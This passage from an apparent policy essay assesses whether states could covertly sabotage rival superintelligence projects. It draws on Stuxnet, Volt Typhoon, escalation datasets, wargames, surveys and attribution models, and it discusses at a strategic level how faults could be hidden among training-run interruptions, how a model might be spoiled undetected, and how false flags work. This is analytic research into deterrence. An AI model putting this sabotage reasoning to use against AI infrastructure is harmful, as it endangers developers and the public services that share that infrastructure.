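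Lindsay concludes in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyberattacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones, and that they are most attractive when deterrence is intact and a state is afraid to attack openly. This supports the idea that sabotage can substitute for war. But if a state chooses a covert attack because it fears the consequences of an open one, the same fear will make it keep the damage small.

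### Iran's response

Iran played the attack down. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that foreign software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Iran did not retaliate with military force, but over the next few years its hackers disrupted the websites of American banks, and in August 2012 they wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. In a leaked memo, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American agency for electronic spying, described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program.

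The covert contest continued for years. Iran and Israel exchanged cyberattacks in 2020 and 2021. *A sliding scale of secrecy* uses these attacks to study why states sometimes publicise such operations. In April 2021 an explosion damaged Natanz again. Rovner and colleagues attribute it to Israel. They think the use of explosives instead of software suggests that states still consider traditional sabotage better for destroying things. Within days, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than it had before. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the site openly.

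Stuxnet stayed below the threshold of war, but it did not settle the dispute. *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* (Healey, 2026) describes it as a third option between war and inaction, which Washington also used to hold Israel back. It may have held Israel back for a time. A state trying to stop superintelligence would need to gain enough time to reach a settlement, or it would face the same choice again.

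### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), offers a general explanation for why cyber operations tend to disappoint. He assesses them on three qualities:

- **Speed** is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- **Intensity** combines how badly the attack harms each target with how many targets it harms.
- **Control** is how far the attacker controls the target's systems and the effects it produces through them.

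Improving the speed, scale or control of a cyberattack usually makes the other two worse. A hacker has to work through systems that someone else designed and can change at any time. Learning how those systems behave without being noticed is slow, so an attacker in a hurry knows less and is more likely to fail or cause the wrong damage. An attack that affects more machines is more likely to be noticed and to have unexpected effects.

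The earlier version of Stuxnet was slow to prepare and did limited damage, but it was precise. The later version was better at reaching its target, but its makers lost control over where it spread and soon lost their secrecy too.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive Russian operations against Ukraine and found that the trade-off limited all three qualities. One of the operations, the NotPetya attack of June 2017, was very intense but poorly controlled. It spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and caused damage often estimated at $10 billion. An attack on AI infrastructure that spread this way could disable hospitals and banks that use the same cloud provider. The victim might then retaliate for damage the saboteur never intended.

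In a later article, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), Maschmeyer adds that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Stopping a rival just before it gets a decisive strategic advantage would be about as important and urgent as a goal can be. In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022), Jason Healey objects that Maschmeyer's pessimism ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer's cases also come from a time before AI could do much hacking. Capable AI agents might shorten preparation, but defenders would have them too, and a leading AI developer might have the best ones.

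A saboteur can also avoid the problem of speed by breaking into systems years before it needs to act. China and the United States have each accused the other of doing this.

### Operations against nuclear-armed states

Iran had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the countries that attacked it with Stuxnet. Those countries had little reason to fear that the attack would start a war they could lose. An attack on American or Chinese AI infrastructure would be far more dangerous, so cases in which the target had nuclear weapons are a better guide.

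Covert cyber operations can involve three acts. Espionage takes information. Pre-positioning keeps hidden access to a system so that the intruder can damage it later. Sabotage does the damage. Lewis (2012), in *In Defense of Stuxnet*, observes that the line between spying and attack is thin because both can use much the same access. He also argues that not all sabotage is an act of war.

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft and Western governments exposed in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The networks held little that a spy would want, and the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. The United States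 publicised the intrusions, helped the victims remove the hackers, and obtained a court order to clean hundreds of infected routers the group had used to hide its traffic. China denied responsibility.

In October 2025 China made a similar accusation. Its Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. Power grids, banks, communications networks and space launches depend on accurate time. According to the ministry, the NSA began by stealing data from employees' phones in 2022, then attacked the center's internal networks in 2023 and 2024 and tried to reach the precision timing system so that it could disable the system later. The ministry said it had stopped the attack and strengthened the center's defenses. The United States did not confirm the claim, and the ministry had an obvious interest in portraying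 Washington as the aggressor.

Both cases suggest that nuclear powers will tolerate extensive intrusion into systems they depend on. They also support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states will prepare attacks on each other's data centers well in advance. But neither intruder is known to have damaged anything, and a government that responds to hidden access with a press release might respond very differently if the intruder used that access to cause damage.

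Interference with North Korea's missiles would be a closer parallel, because it would have damaged part of a nuclear deterrent. In March 2017 the *New York Times* reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the missile tests of North Korea, which had tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The country's medium-range Musudan missile failed in most of its tests in 2016. No war followed, and North Korea is not known to have retaliated for the reported interference.

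This gives only limited support to the view that states respond to the visible damage and not to the stakes. Several specialists thought the failures had ordinary causes, such as a difficult engine and a rushed series of tests. If they are right, North Korea had little to retaliate for. If the sabotage did work, North Korea may not have known, in which case its restraint is no guide to how it would treat an attack it recognised. North Korea was also far weaker than the United States. Any delay was short, because North Korea switched to other missiles and successfully tested intercontinental ones in July and November 2017.

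None of these cases combines a nuclear-armed victim, proven damage to something vital, and proof that the victim knew about it. They therefore don't show how Washington or Beijing would respond to the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

### What a months-long delay would take

Training a large AI model means running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Chips, cables and software fail so often that developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. After a fault, they replace the broken part and continue from the latest checkpoint.

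Interruptions were routine when Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Meta reported that over 54 days in 2024, a cluster of 16,384 chips had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, yet spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Even if interruptions caused all the lost time, the average loss was less than 17 minutes per interruption.

A saboteur could hide a few extra faults among those that already interrupt a training run, but such faults are easy to repair and would cause little delay. Suppose a run should last 90 days and loses 10% of its time to interruptions of 17 minutes each. Two extra faults a day might pass for bad luck, but they would delay the run by less than three days. Doubling its length would take about 38 extra faults a day on top of the usual eight or nine, and the engineers would certainly look for a cause.

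A saboteur might instead try to spoil the model without stopping the run. The developer would then lose the work done between the start of the damage and its discovery, plus the time needed to find the cause and a clean copy to restore. If it noticed after three days and spent a week investigating, it would lose ten days. To cause a delay of several months, the damage would have to ruin the model yet escape the engineers' notice for most of that time. Developers test their models throughout training to catch ordinary mistakes early, and AI agents, which already monitor training runs well, are making this easier.

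The investigation could still delay the project. If engineers found that someone had tampered with a run but couldn't tell how, they might distrust their other models and saved copies too, and stop work until they had checked everything. Some of the lost time at Natanz probably came from this kind of confusion. Sabotage causes the most confusion when its victims don't suspect it, but the staff of a national superintelligence project would suspect it from the start, especially if rivals had announced their escalation ladder as recommended under MAIM.

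A developer could not undo lasting physical damage by restoring saved copies. Large transformers and other specialised electrical equipment can take a year or more to replace, so losing them might delay work at that site by months. The developer would also know at once that something had gone badly wrong. If it had enough spare chips, it could move the work to another site, much as Iran replaced its broken centrifuges. That might be harder in AI, because advanced chips are scarcer, particularly for Chinese companies, than IR-1 centrifuges were in Iran.

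A short delay could matter more in an AI race than it did for Iran, which Langner describes as following a long-term strategy. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, so a three-month delay would halve the US lead. Even a hidden loss of 10% of a project's working time would add up to about five weeks over a year. That might help a close rival catch up, but it would do little for a country that was years behind, such as Russia.

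### Secrecy against effect

Whether covert sabotage can be effective depends on what the saboteur has to hide. Rovner and colleagues distinguish covert operations from clandestine ones, which the victim doesn't notice. An attack that delays an AI project by months probably can't stay clandestine for long, but it could stay covert. The saboteur's safety then depends on whether the victim can identify the saboteur or is willing to accept the loss.

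Deniability protects an attacker less when there are few suspects. If an American data center failed just as its owner was approaching superintelligence, Washington would suspect Beijing with or without technical evidence. Rovner and colleagues also point out that operations small enough to remain deniable rarely harm the victim enough to make it change course. Under MAIM, this makes it even harder to compel a builder to stop.

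A rival might attack even if it expected to achieve little. By the earlier decision rule, if a major war is twice as bad as domination and a covert attack carries a 1% risk of starting one, the attack only has to cut the chance of domination by more than two percentage points. Deterring the builder is much harder, because the builder has to expect sabotage to very probably succeed. Stuxnet and its successors make it plausible that a state would try covert sabotage, but not that it would reliably stop a well-funded project whose staff are watching for sabotage.

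The public record may understate how often sabotage succeeds. A perfectly hidden operation would never become a case study, and its victim would blame bad parts or bad engineering, as some outsiders did for the Musudan missile's failures. But even secret sabotage would probably leave some trace if it set a major program back by years, at least in defectors' accounts or opened archives.

AI developers could provide better evidence by having a trusted team interfere with some of their less important training runs, without telling the engineers responsible, and measuring how much time each run lost before anyone noticed. If the team could regularly delay runs by a month or more despite alert engineers, covert sabotage would be a much more serious threat than Stuxnet suggests. If the engineers usually caught the interference within days, a saboteur that needed a long delay would have to do obviously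 deliberate damage.

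## How governments and publics respond to cyberattacks

When sabotage is obviously deliberate, the saboteur's safety depends on how the victim chooses to respond. Researchers have studied such choices using records of past cyber operations, opinion surveys, and wargames in which people play a country's leaders in an invented crisis. Most of these researchers find that cyberattacks rarely provoke military force. But very little of this research concerns data centers, and most of the real attacks it covers were mild.

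### The record of known operations

The political scientists Ryan Maness, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen maintain the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a list of known cyber operations between rival states such as the United States and Russia. In a 2019 Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen used it to study 272 operations between 2000 and 2016, each of which might include thousands of intrusions. Most were espionage or brief disruption, such as flooding a website with traffic. The operations most similar to sabotaging a training run were the roughly 40, or about 15%, that tried to damage or destroy part of a network.

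The victim launched a cyber operation in return within a year in only 89 cases, or 33%. Of these responses, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website. Responses usually matched the original attack in severity and rarely exceeded it. Of the 35 stronger responses, 25 were American replies to repeated Russian and Chinese operations, so the record contains little evidence of how China responds to attacks.

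Valeriano and Jensen think rivals often use cyber operations as a substitute for riskier military ones. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, for example, hackers flooded the websites of Turkish state banks and government offices with traffic. But cyber operations seldom change a government's policy. Only 11 of the 272 operations (4%) seem to have won even a temporary concession, and in each of those cases the attacker also used other tools, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. Many of the operations had more modest aims, but the low success rate is still a bad sign for MAIM, which may need sabotage to make a government abandon a project it values highly.

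Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan attribute the mild responses to the limits of cyberweapons. A government that wants to hit back hard needs access to the right networks, which can take months or years to get. It can't be sure how much damage its attack will do, and attacking may reveal its access and end any spying that depended on it. These limits explain why cyber retaliation is often slow and weak, but not why a badly hurt victim would limit itself to cyber retaliation.

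Valeriano and Jensen's 33% also leaves out other kinds of response. According to The Washington Post, the Obama administration preferred sanctions and indictments because they didn't risk a cycle of digital retaliation, while the Trump administration was more willing to hit back online. Some victims that seem to have done nothing may therefore have responded in another way, or in secret. The figures stop in 2016, although the researchers announced a new version of the dataset in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*.

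A more serious problem, raised earlier, is that governments avoid attacks they expect to start a war. In an H-Diplo roundtable on earlier work by Valeriano and Maness, Lindsay noted that they repeatedly argue that states fear military retaliation for extreme attacks. If they are right, the record can't show how a victim would respond to such an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which examines a possible crisis between the United States and China, gives the usual scholarly explanation for the lack of escalation, which is that most cyberattacks haven't been destructive enough to make a crisis worse.

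Even without this problem, the sample would be small. If each of 40 destructive operations had independently carried a 7% risk of war, there would still be about a 5% chance that none led to war. So 40 attacks without a war could not rule out a risk of several percent per attack. In the earlier table, where war is twice as bad as domination, an attack that cuts the chance of domination by ten percentage points is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below 5%, and the record can't show whether it is.

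### A nuclear crisis with a cyberweapon

Wargames can include attacks that no government has yet tried. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes an unusually large wargame, with 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American and more than half were senior professionals, though only about one in six had nuclear expertise.

Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbor took over a disputed region. In the second, the neighbor invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Some teams learned that they had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the neighbor from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbor had such a weapon against them, and the rest faced both conditions or neither.

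| What the team was told | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Planned a cyberattack on nuclear command, second crisis | Planned nuclear use, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the cyberweapon | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both sides have it | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only the neighbor has it | 28% | just over 30%, with the row below | 0% |
| Neither side has it | 28% | see above | 0% |

The teams that feared losing control of their nuclear weapons held back, partly because they doubted that the weapons would work. Many scholars had expected a country in that position to panic and strike first. The teams with a cyberweapon were more aggressive. Of the 43 that explicitly planned to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces in the second crisis, 19 combined a cyberattack with other means, such as air strikes, and only four planned to use other means without a cyberattack. Nearly a third of the teams without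 a cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway.

However, no team chose to use nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9% did in the second. The 21% in the table is only about six teams, since the groups averaged fewer than 30 teams each.

Many players used the cyberweapon because they thought it less likely to cause escalation than other options, especially since they expected it to stay covert. They thought this even though the target was a nuclear command system. If real officials think the same way, they may underestimate the risk of sabotaging a data center.

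The threatened teams' restraint is less relevant. They held back partly because the neighbor might be able to disable their nuclear weapons, whereas a state that had just lost a training run would still have working ones. They also knew only that the neighbor could attack their command system, so they never had to decide how to respond to an actual attack.

Some of these teams showed restraint but still took risks, giving junior commanders authority to launch or planning to automate the decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy attacked only the command system. In a real crisis, such an order could turn a cyberattack into a nuclear war without any further decision by the country's leaders.

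Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberweapon more powerful than a real one would probably be. They also had nobody play the neighbor, so that they could compare teams directly. The players therefore never saw an enemy respond to their plans, and the game can't show whether the attacks they thought were safe would actually have been safe.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later paper on the same problem, puts more weight on how a country builds its networks. A state may be tempted to escalate deliberately when a network depends on a few central points. Entanglement, where civilian, conventional military and nuclear functions share facilities or networks, makes accidental escalation more likely. For example, if a saboteur attacked a training site that also handled military communications, the site's government might not know which function the saboteur meant to disrupt.

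### Cyberattacks that kill Americans

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran three games about cyberattacks that caused American deaths, because a game about nuclear command can't show how the US government would respond to damage at home. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes the results. Senior experts from government, industry and research played members of the president's cabinet, and at the end the organisers asked them whether the country was at war.

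| | Russia game | China game | Iran game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Power grid in winter | Chicago water plant | Hoover Dam |
| Deaths | A few, indirectly | Tens | Thousands |
| Confidence about the attacker | Very low | Low | High |
| "At war" votes | 6 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 9 |

The players in the Iran game quickly called for military strikes, and some discussed overthrowing Iran's government. Players in the other two games were much more cautious, worrying that they might start a third world war or punish an innocent country. Six of the ten players in the Russia game thought the country was at war, but the group looked for limited measures, such as sending troops to Poland or targeting Russian mercenaries in Africa. So a government might decide that an attack was an act of war and still not want to fight.

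In the China game, which most resembled the rivalry over AI, China had blockaded Taiwan and disrupted American military communications as well as launching a cyberattack. The players seemed to think that all three acts together were enough for war, but that no single one was. Sabotaging a data center during a crisis over Taiwan might therefore provoke a much harsher response than doing so in a quiet year.

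In all three games, the players agreed that the United States should respond with at least a cyberattack of its own, but they doubted that this would deter anyone. Players with cyber expertise warned that an attack on Russian infrastructure could take weeks to prepare, as Borghard and Lonergan would expect. Others wanted retaliation that the public could see rather than a covert operation.

Most players also thought that the attacker's intentions didn't matter. One player in the Iran game cared only about results and changing the enemy's view of the risks. This is a problem for MAIM, because a saboteur would want the victim to understand that it meant only to stop one project. One player in the Russia game recognised that Moscow might want an aggressive option short of a world war, but another argued that accepting this would let Russia win.

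Harding and her colleagues are careful not to generalise from three games. Iran was the weakest opponent, caused the most deaths and was the easiest to identify, so nobody can tell which of these made the players more aggressive. The groups were also so small that two more yes votes in the Russia game would have raised the share in favour from 60% to 80%. The researchers assumed that a bomb that killed a dozen people in Chicago would have seemed a clear act of war, but they didn't run that version for comparison.

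An attack on a data center might kill nobody, which should make retaliation less likely. But no player in these games had just lost a project that seemed likely to decide the balance of power.

In July 2026, CSIS ran an exercise in which members of Congress considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The organisers of another exercise want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting an open conflict (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). Such exercises give officials practice with attacks that fall short of open conflict, but a single run can't show which features of an attack influence their decisions.

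### Crises over AI

In one of RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), players faced a $200 billion Chinese program and later learned that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. RAND found that players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage chose options that could destabilize relations with China more seriously. They also favored acting faster than the government's normal procedures allow. Players who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

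This supports the idea that beliefs about the stakes affect how far officials will go. But the players were deciding how to react to a rival's progress, not to an attack. Another exercise, Robot Insurgency, opened with a massive cyberattack that the government struggled to trace. RAND ran the same scenario four times with different participants, which shows how much officials disagree about it. To find out whether they would react differently to another target or a clearer culprit, the organisers would have to change those details. They could do this on a large scale, since Girven counts 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios at RAND in about a year.

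RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a mathematical model, which is further from real decisions than any of these exercises. In the model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage its rival whatever the rival does. Repeated interaction makes the contest less stable. Real rivals have been hacking each other for decades, and their responses have mostly stayed proportionate. That record doesn't necessarily contradict the model, which assumes much higher stakes than most of those operations involved.

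### What the public would support

Surveys can reach many more people than wargames, and researchers can easily change one detail of an attack at a time. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, who also led the nuclear wargame, asked Americans about attacks that did the same damage by different means. People were less willing to retaliate with military force if the attack was a cyberattack. Kreps and Schneider compare this reluctance to a firebreak, a gap that stops a fire from spreading.

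If this holds for data centers, the public would be less eager for war after a cyberattack that stopped a training run for three months than after a missile strike that caused the same delay. That supports the order of MAIM's escalation ladder, which puts cyberattacks below physical ones. The firebreak between cyber and physical attacks would offer less protection against escalation if the victim's leaders cared mainly about the delay itself.

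Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin tested another explanation by varying the means of attack, the damage, how certain people could be about the attacker, and how soon they found out. They concluded that covertness had the largest effect on support for retaliation, while the scale of the damage made little difference. So a covert physical attack might provoke less public anger than an openly acknowledged cyberattack.

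Both surveys measured what ordinary Americans said about a hypothetical attack. A president would also hear from military commanders and intelligence agencies, and would have to consider the enemy's next move. Public opinion would still matter, and the CSIS players worried about how a hidden response would look to voters. China's leaders have more control over what their public learns about an attack, so American surveys are an especially poor guide to the pressure they would face.

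### Where the evidence conflicts

Researchers disagree about whether cyber retaliation can calm a crisis. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders an "offramp", a way to respond without military force. *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) supports this with an experimental wargame. But the CSIS players thought cyber retaliation would take too long and achieve too little.

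The difference may lie in what the players were responding to. A leader in a border standoff may welcome a cyberattack as a milder option than an air strike. After a cyberattack has killed people at home, the same option may look inadequate. A critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses stresses that Jensen and Valeriano studied whether and how states should use cyber operations during a military crisis. How a state would respond to sabotage in peacetime is a different question. Even for a military crisis, the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* cautions policymakers against expecting too much of offramps.

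The CSIS games also seem to conflict with Hedgecock and Sukin's survey, because the players were most aggressive in the Iran game, which had the highest death toll. But that was also the only game in which they knew who was responsible, and this certainty may have contributed as much to their aggression as the deaths did. Or the public and experienced officials may care about different things.

The findings are more consistent on how people see cyberattacks. Players in the nuclear wargame considered them less escalatory than other options, the survey respondents were less willing to answer them with force, and some players in the CSIS games hesitated to call even a deadly one an act of war. This should reassure a saboteur that used only cyber means, but that reassurance also makes an attack more likely.

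It is hard to say whether wargames make players too bold or too cautious. Players can't lose their own cities, which might make them reckless. But they also haven't just watched a real attack on their country, and they can't be voted out for looking weak. Real leaders might therefore be both angrier and more frightened than players. Valeriano and Jensen mention that President Trump, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, once complained that an adviser's cyber operations were going to get him into a war. Trump had the final say, even though the historical record would have supported the adviser.

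### Testing responses to attacks on data centers

The earlier proposal was to present officials with the same attack on either an ordinary data center or one close to achieving superintelligence. This would separate the effect of the stakes on their response from the effect of the damage. A larger version could also vary the means of attack. Half the teams would learn that hackers had ruined a training run, and half that a small drone had destroyed the data center's power supply. Either attack would set the project back three months and kill nobody. The organisers could also vary how sure the intelligence agencies were about who was responsible.

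CSIS has run three games and would like to run another 30 to 40, which would be a big improvement but still a small sample. To find out whether some feature of the attack raised the share of teams choosing military force from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 teams with that feature and 80 without it. This assumes the usual standards of a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With only 20 teams on each side, they could reliably detect only a jump from 20% to about 60%. But if they gave each team a random combination of features, they could use the same 160 teams to test the means, the stakes and the certainty about the attacker at once. RAND's 52 runs and Schneider's 115 teams suggest that this is feasible.

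Some teams should also play several rounds against a live opponent, so that the organisers could see whether retaliation dies down or grows and whether the saboteur correctly predicts the victim's reaction. Teams of former Chinese officials would be especially valuable, because nearly all the existing evidence comes from Americans. If they couldn't take part openly, researchers could at least compare American specialists on China with other players, though the specialists may be wrong about Beijing too.

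Researchers could also improve the records by adding sanctions, indictments and military moves to the list of responses, and by noting how important the victim considered the target at the time. They could search archives for cyberattacks that leaders planned and then called off. If they often did so for fear of war, the mild responses since 2000 would be better evidence of attackers' caution than of victims' tolerance.

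The wargame could also test whether an attacker would face less retaliation if it first stopped its own superintelligence project and invited inspectors. Some teams would learn that the attacker had done this, and others that it was still developing superintelligence. If the first group retaliated much less, MAIM's proponents would have good reason to require any saboteur to halt its own program first. If both groups retaliated about equally, even a state that wanted both sides to stop would have to expect the same retaliation as one trying to get ahead.

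## How attribution shapes retaliation

A government that wants to punish sabotage has to decide whom to punish. The CSIS games and Hedgecock and Sukin's survey suggest that retaliation is less likely when the attacker stays hidden. A state thinking of sabotaging a data center would therefore want to know how well its victim could trace the attack.

### From technical traces to an accusation

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes between the machine behind an attack, the person who operated it and the party ultimately responsible. A computer in Shanghai might belong to an innocent company, while the hacker using it might be in another country and may or may not work for a government. Before retaliating, a state must decide which party to hold responsible, and that decision is partly political.

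*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how investigators identify who carried out a cyber attack. Technical staff work out how the intruders got in and what they did, and look for reused code and servers, language settings, working hours and careless mistakes. When American prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, for example, they noted that the hackers' servers were active during Shanghai business hours and went quiet at lunchtime. Analysts then combine such clues with other intelligence and compare possible explanations. Senior officials judge who was responsible and why, and decide what to say about it.

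Investigators may learn exactly how malicious code entered a network, but they tend to be less certain about who was responsible and why. They can rarely infer a motive from the code, so intelligence from outside the network often matters more. After hackers stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and other American organisations in the late 1990s, military investigators used intercepted communications and human sources. They also studied old overhead images to see whether suspect buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible. In another case, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's online name to a real person, whose photo album led the researcher to a Chinese military building in Shanghai.

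Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that the most convincing published evidence usually comes from an attacker's mistake, and they expect even skilled attackers to keep making mistakes. But investigators mostly publish cases they have solved, which makes attribution look easier than it is.

A government may also know who attacked but be unwilling to explain how it knows, because doing so could expose its spies or methods. In October 2012 the American defense secretary, Leon Panetta, described the attack on Aramco in a speech and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, but did not say Iran was responsible. The 2014 indictment was far more detailed. Publishing details makes an accusation more believable and lets outside experts test it, which would matter to a government that wanted its allies to support retaliation.

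### Why serious attacks are easier to trace

How much effort goes into investigating an attack depends largely on the damage it did. Rid and Buchanan note that a company may not bother to investigate an intrusion that did no obvious harm, whereas a government will devote a lot of resources to finding out who caused a disaster. Jon Lindsay similarly argued in 2015 that anonymity protects people who carry out many minor attacks, but becomes less reliable as the target gets more valuable and the operation more complex.

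Complex sabotage also narrows the list of suspects. The makers of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and probably some of the centrifuges to test their code on, which few governments could have obtained. A cyberattack that delayed an AI project by months would probably require similarly detailed knowledge of the project's hardware and defenses. The United States and China are well equipped to investigate such an attack, though the same skills help them hide their own attacks.

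Insiders are the most common culprits in the few known cases of sabotage of industrial control systems. An angry or frightened employee of an AI company could do serious damage alone, or a foreign government could recruit one. Either kind of attack would need much less preparation than Stuxnet did.

Time is another limit, because political events may move faster than an investigation. A country that thinks it has a six-month lead in AI can't spend a year finding out who sabotaged it. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* that knowing who attacked is not enough for deterrence and that the additional analysis takes longer. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a cyberattack that causes a minor power cut. It could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much worse, or an accident by hackers who were only exploring the network. If the power failed at a data center,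 the victim could correctly identify China as the attacker and still misjudge what China was trying to do.

### How uncertain blame weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that several states might attack and that may retaliate against any of them. Because its evidence is imperfect, the defender can detect an attack that never happened, miss a real one or blame the wrong state.

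Blaming the wrong attacker nearly had serious consequences in 1998. While the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, intruders took sensitive data from Pentagon computers through a connection in Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, retaliating against an innocent state has a cost, which Baliga and colleagues set at 1, and retaliation also brings some benefit, y. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, the defender retaliates when

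β > 1 − y

So if the benefit is a quarter of the cost of a mistake, the defender has to be more than 75% sure.

A potential attacker weighs what it would gain against how much an attack would increase its risk of retaliation. Suppose the United States would retaliate against China after 40% of Chinese attacks, but also 15% of the time when nobody had attacked, because of false alarms. Attacking would then raise China's risk by only 25 percentage points. Blaming China for every failure therefore gives China less reason to hold back.

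If one state attacks more often, investigators more readily blame it for any attack, which makes attacking safer for other states. According to American officials, Russian military hackers exploited this in 2018 by attacking the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. The model predicts that attackers will most often imitate aggressive states whose attacks are easy to detect and identify.

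Better detection can make deterrence worse. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia. It misses a third of them, but the evidence from the rest is good enough for it to retaliate. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones often look like Saudi attacks. Iran can no longer trust evidence that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of those Saudi attacks look Israeli, which weakens the evidence against Israel too. Iran ends up retaliating against neither country, and both attack whenever they can.

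A more certain way to identify an attacker can also make an attack more likely. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack that seems to come from North Korea but lacks the code would then look more like a false alarm, so the United States would be less willing to respond. In the paper's numerical example, this raises North Korea's chance of attacking from 25% to 33%.

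In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, and detecting more attacks helps if the defender can tell who was behind them. This gives an AI company a reason to invest in telling sabotage apart from ordinary breakdowns before investing in more alarms.

The model assumes that a defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty. This assumption is disputed when both sides are nuclear powers, and better attribution would not deter much if the victim was too afraid of war to act on it.

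### A worked example

Suppose a training run at an American data center has been ruined. Before seeing any evidence, officials think there is a 60% chance that China did it, 25% that Russia did, and 15% that it was someone else or an accident. Investigators then find code like that used in earlier Chinese operations. They estimate the chance of finding such code at 80% if China was responsible, 20% if Russia was, and 10% otherwise.

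Multiplying each starting estimate by the chance of the evidence gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for China, 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for Russia and 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 for the rest. China's share of the total is 0.48 / 0.545, or 88%.

But another attacker may have copied the Chinese code to mislead investigators, a tactic called a false flag. If that possibility raises the chance of finding the code to 50% for a Russian attack and 40% for an attack by any other suspect, the probability that China was responsible falls to 0.48 / 0.665, or 72%.

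| What officials know | China | Russia | Other or accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Chinese-looking code, hard to fake | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Chinese-looking code, easier to fake | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| The easily faked code and an intercepted message | 94% | 4% | 2% |

With a 75% threshold, the United States would retaliate if the code was hard to fake but not if it was easy to fake, even though investigators found the same code in both cases. The possibility of a false flag can therefore protect China when it is guilty, even if nobody has tried one.

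The last row adds an intercepted message that officials would have a 60% chance of finding if China was guilty and a 10% chance of finding if it wasn't. The message strengthens the case against China much more than finding more of the same code would, because an imitator could have copied all of the code but couldn't easily fake a conversation between Chinese officials.

How sure officials need to be also depends on what they plan to do. Imposing sanctions on the wrong country is embarrassing, while a missile strike on the wrong nuclear power could be catastrophic. If a mistaken strike would do twenty times as much harm as a justified one would do good, officials would need to be more than 95% sure, and even with the intercepted message they would be slightly less sure than that.

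Uncertainty about who attacked pushes a defender toward mild retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that having a milder option can weaken deterrence, because the defender will sometimes use it when the threat of something harsher would have prevented the attack. Committing to a policy in advance can help, though the best policy may call for less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Their National Interest article, *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, warns that focusing on China and Russia and hitting back hard after every attack could tempt other adversaries to attack and lead to punishing the wrong country.

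### When both sides keep the secret

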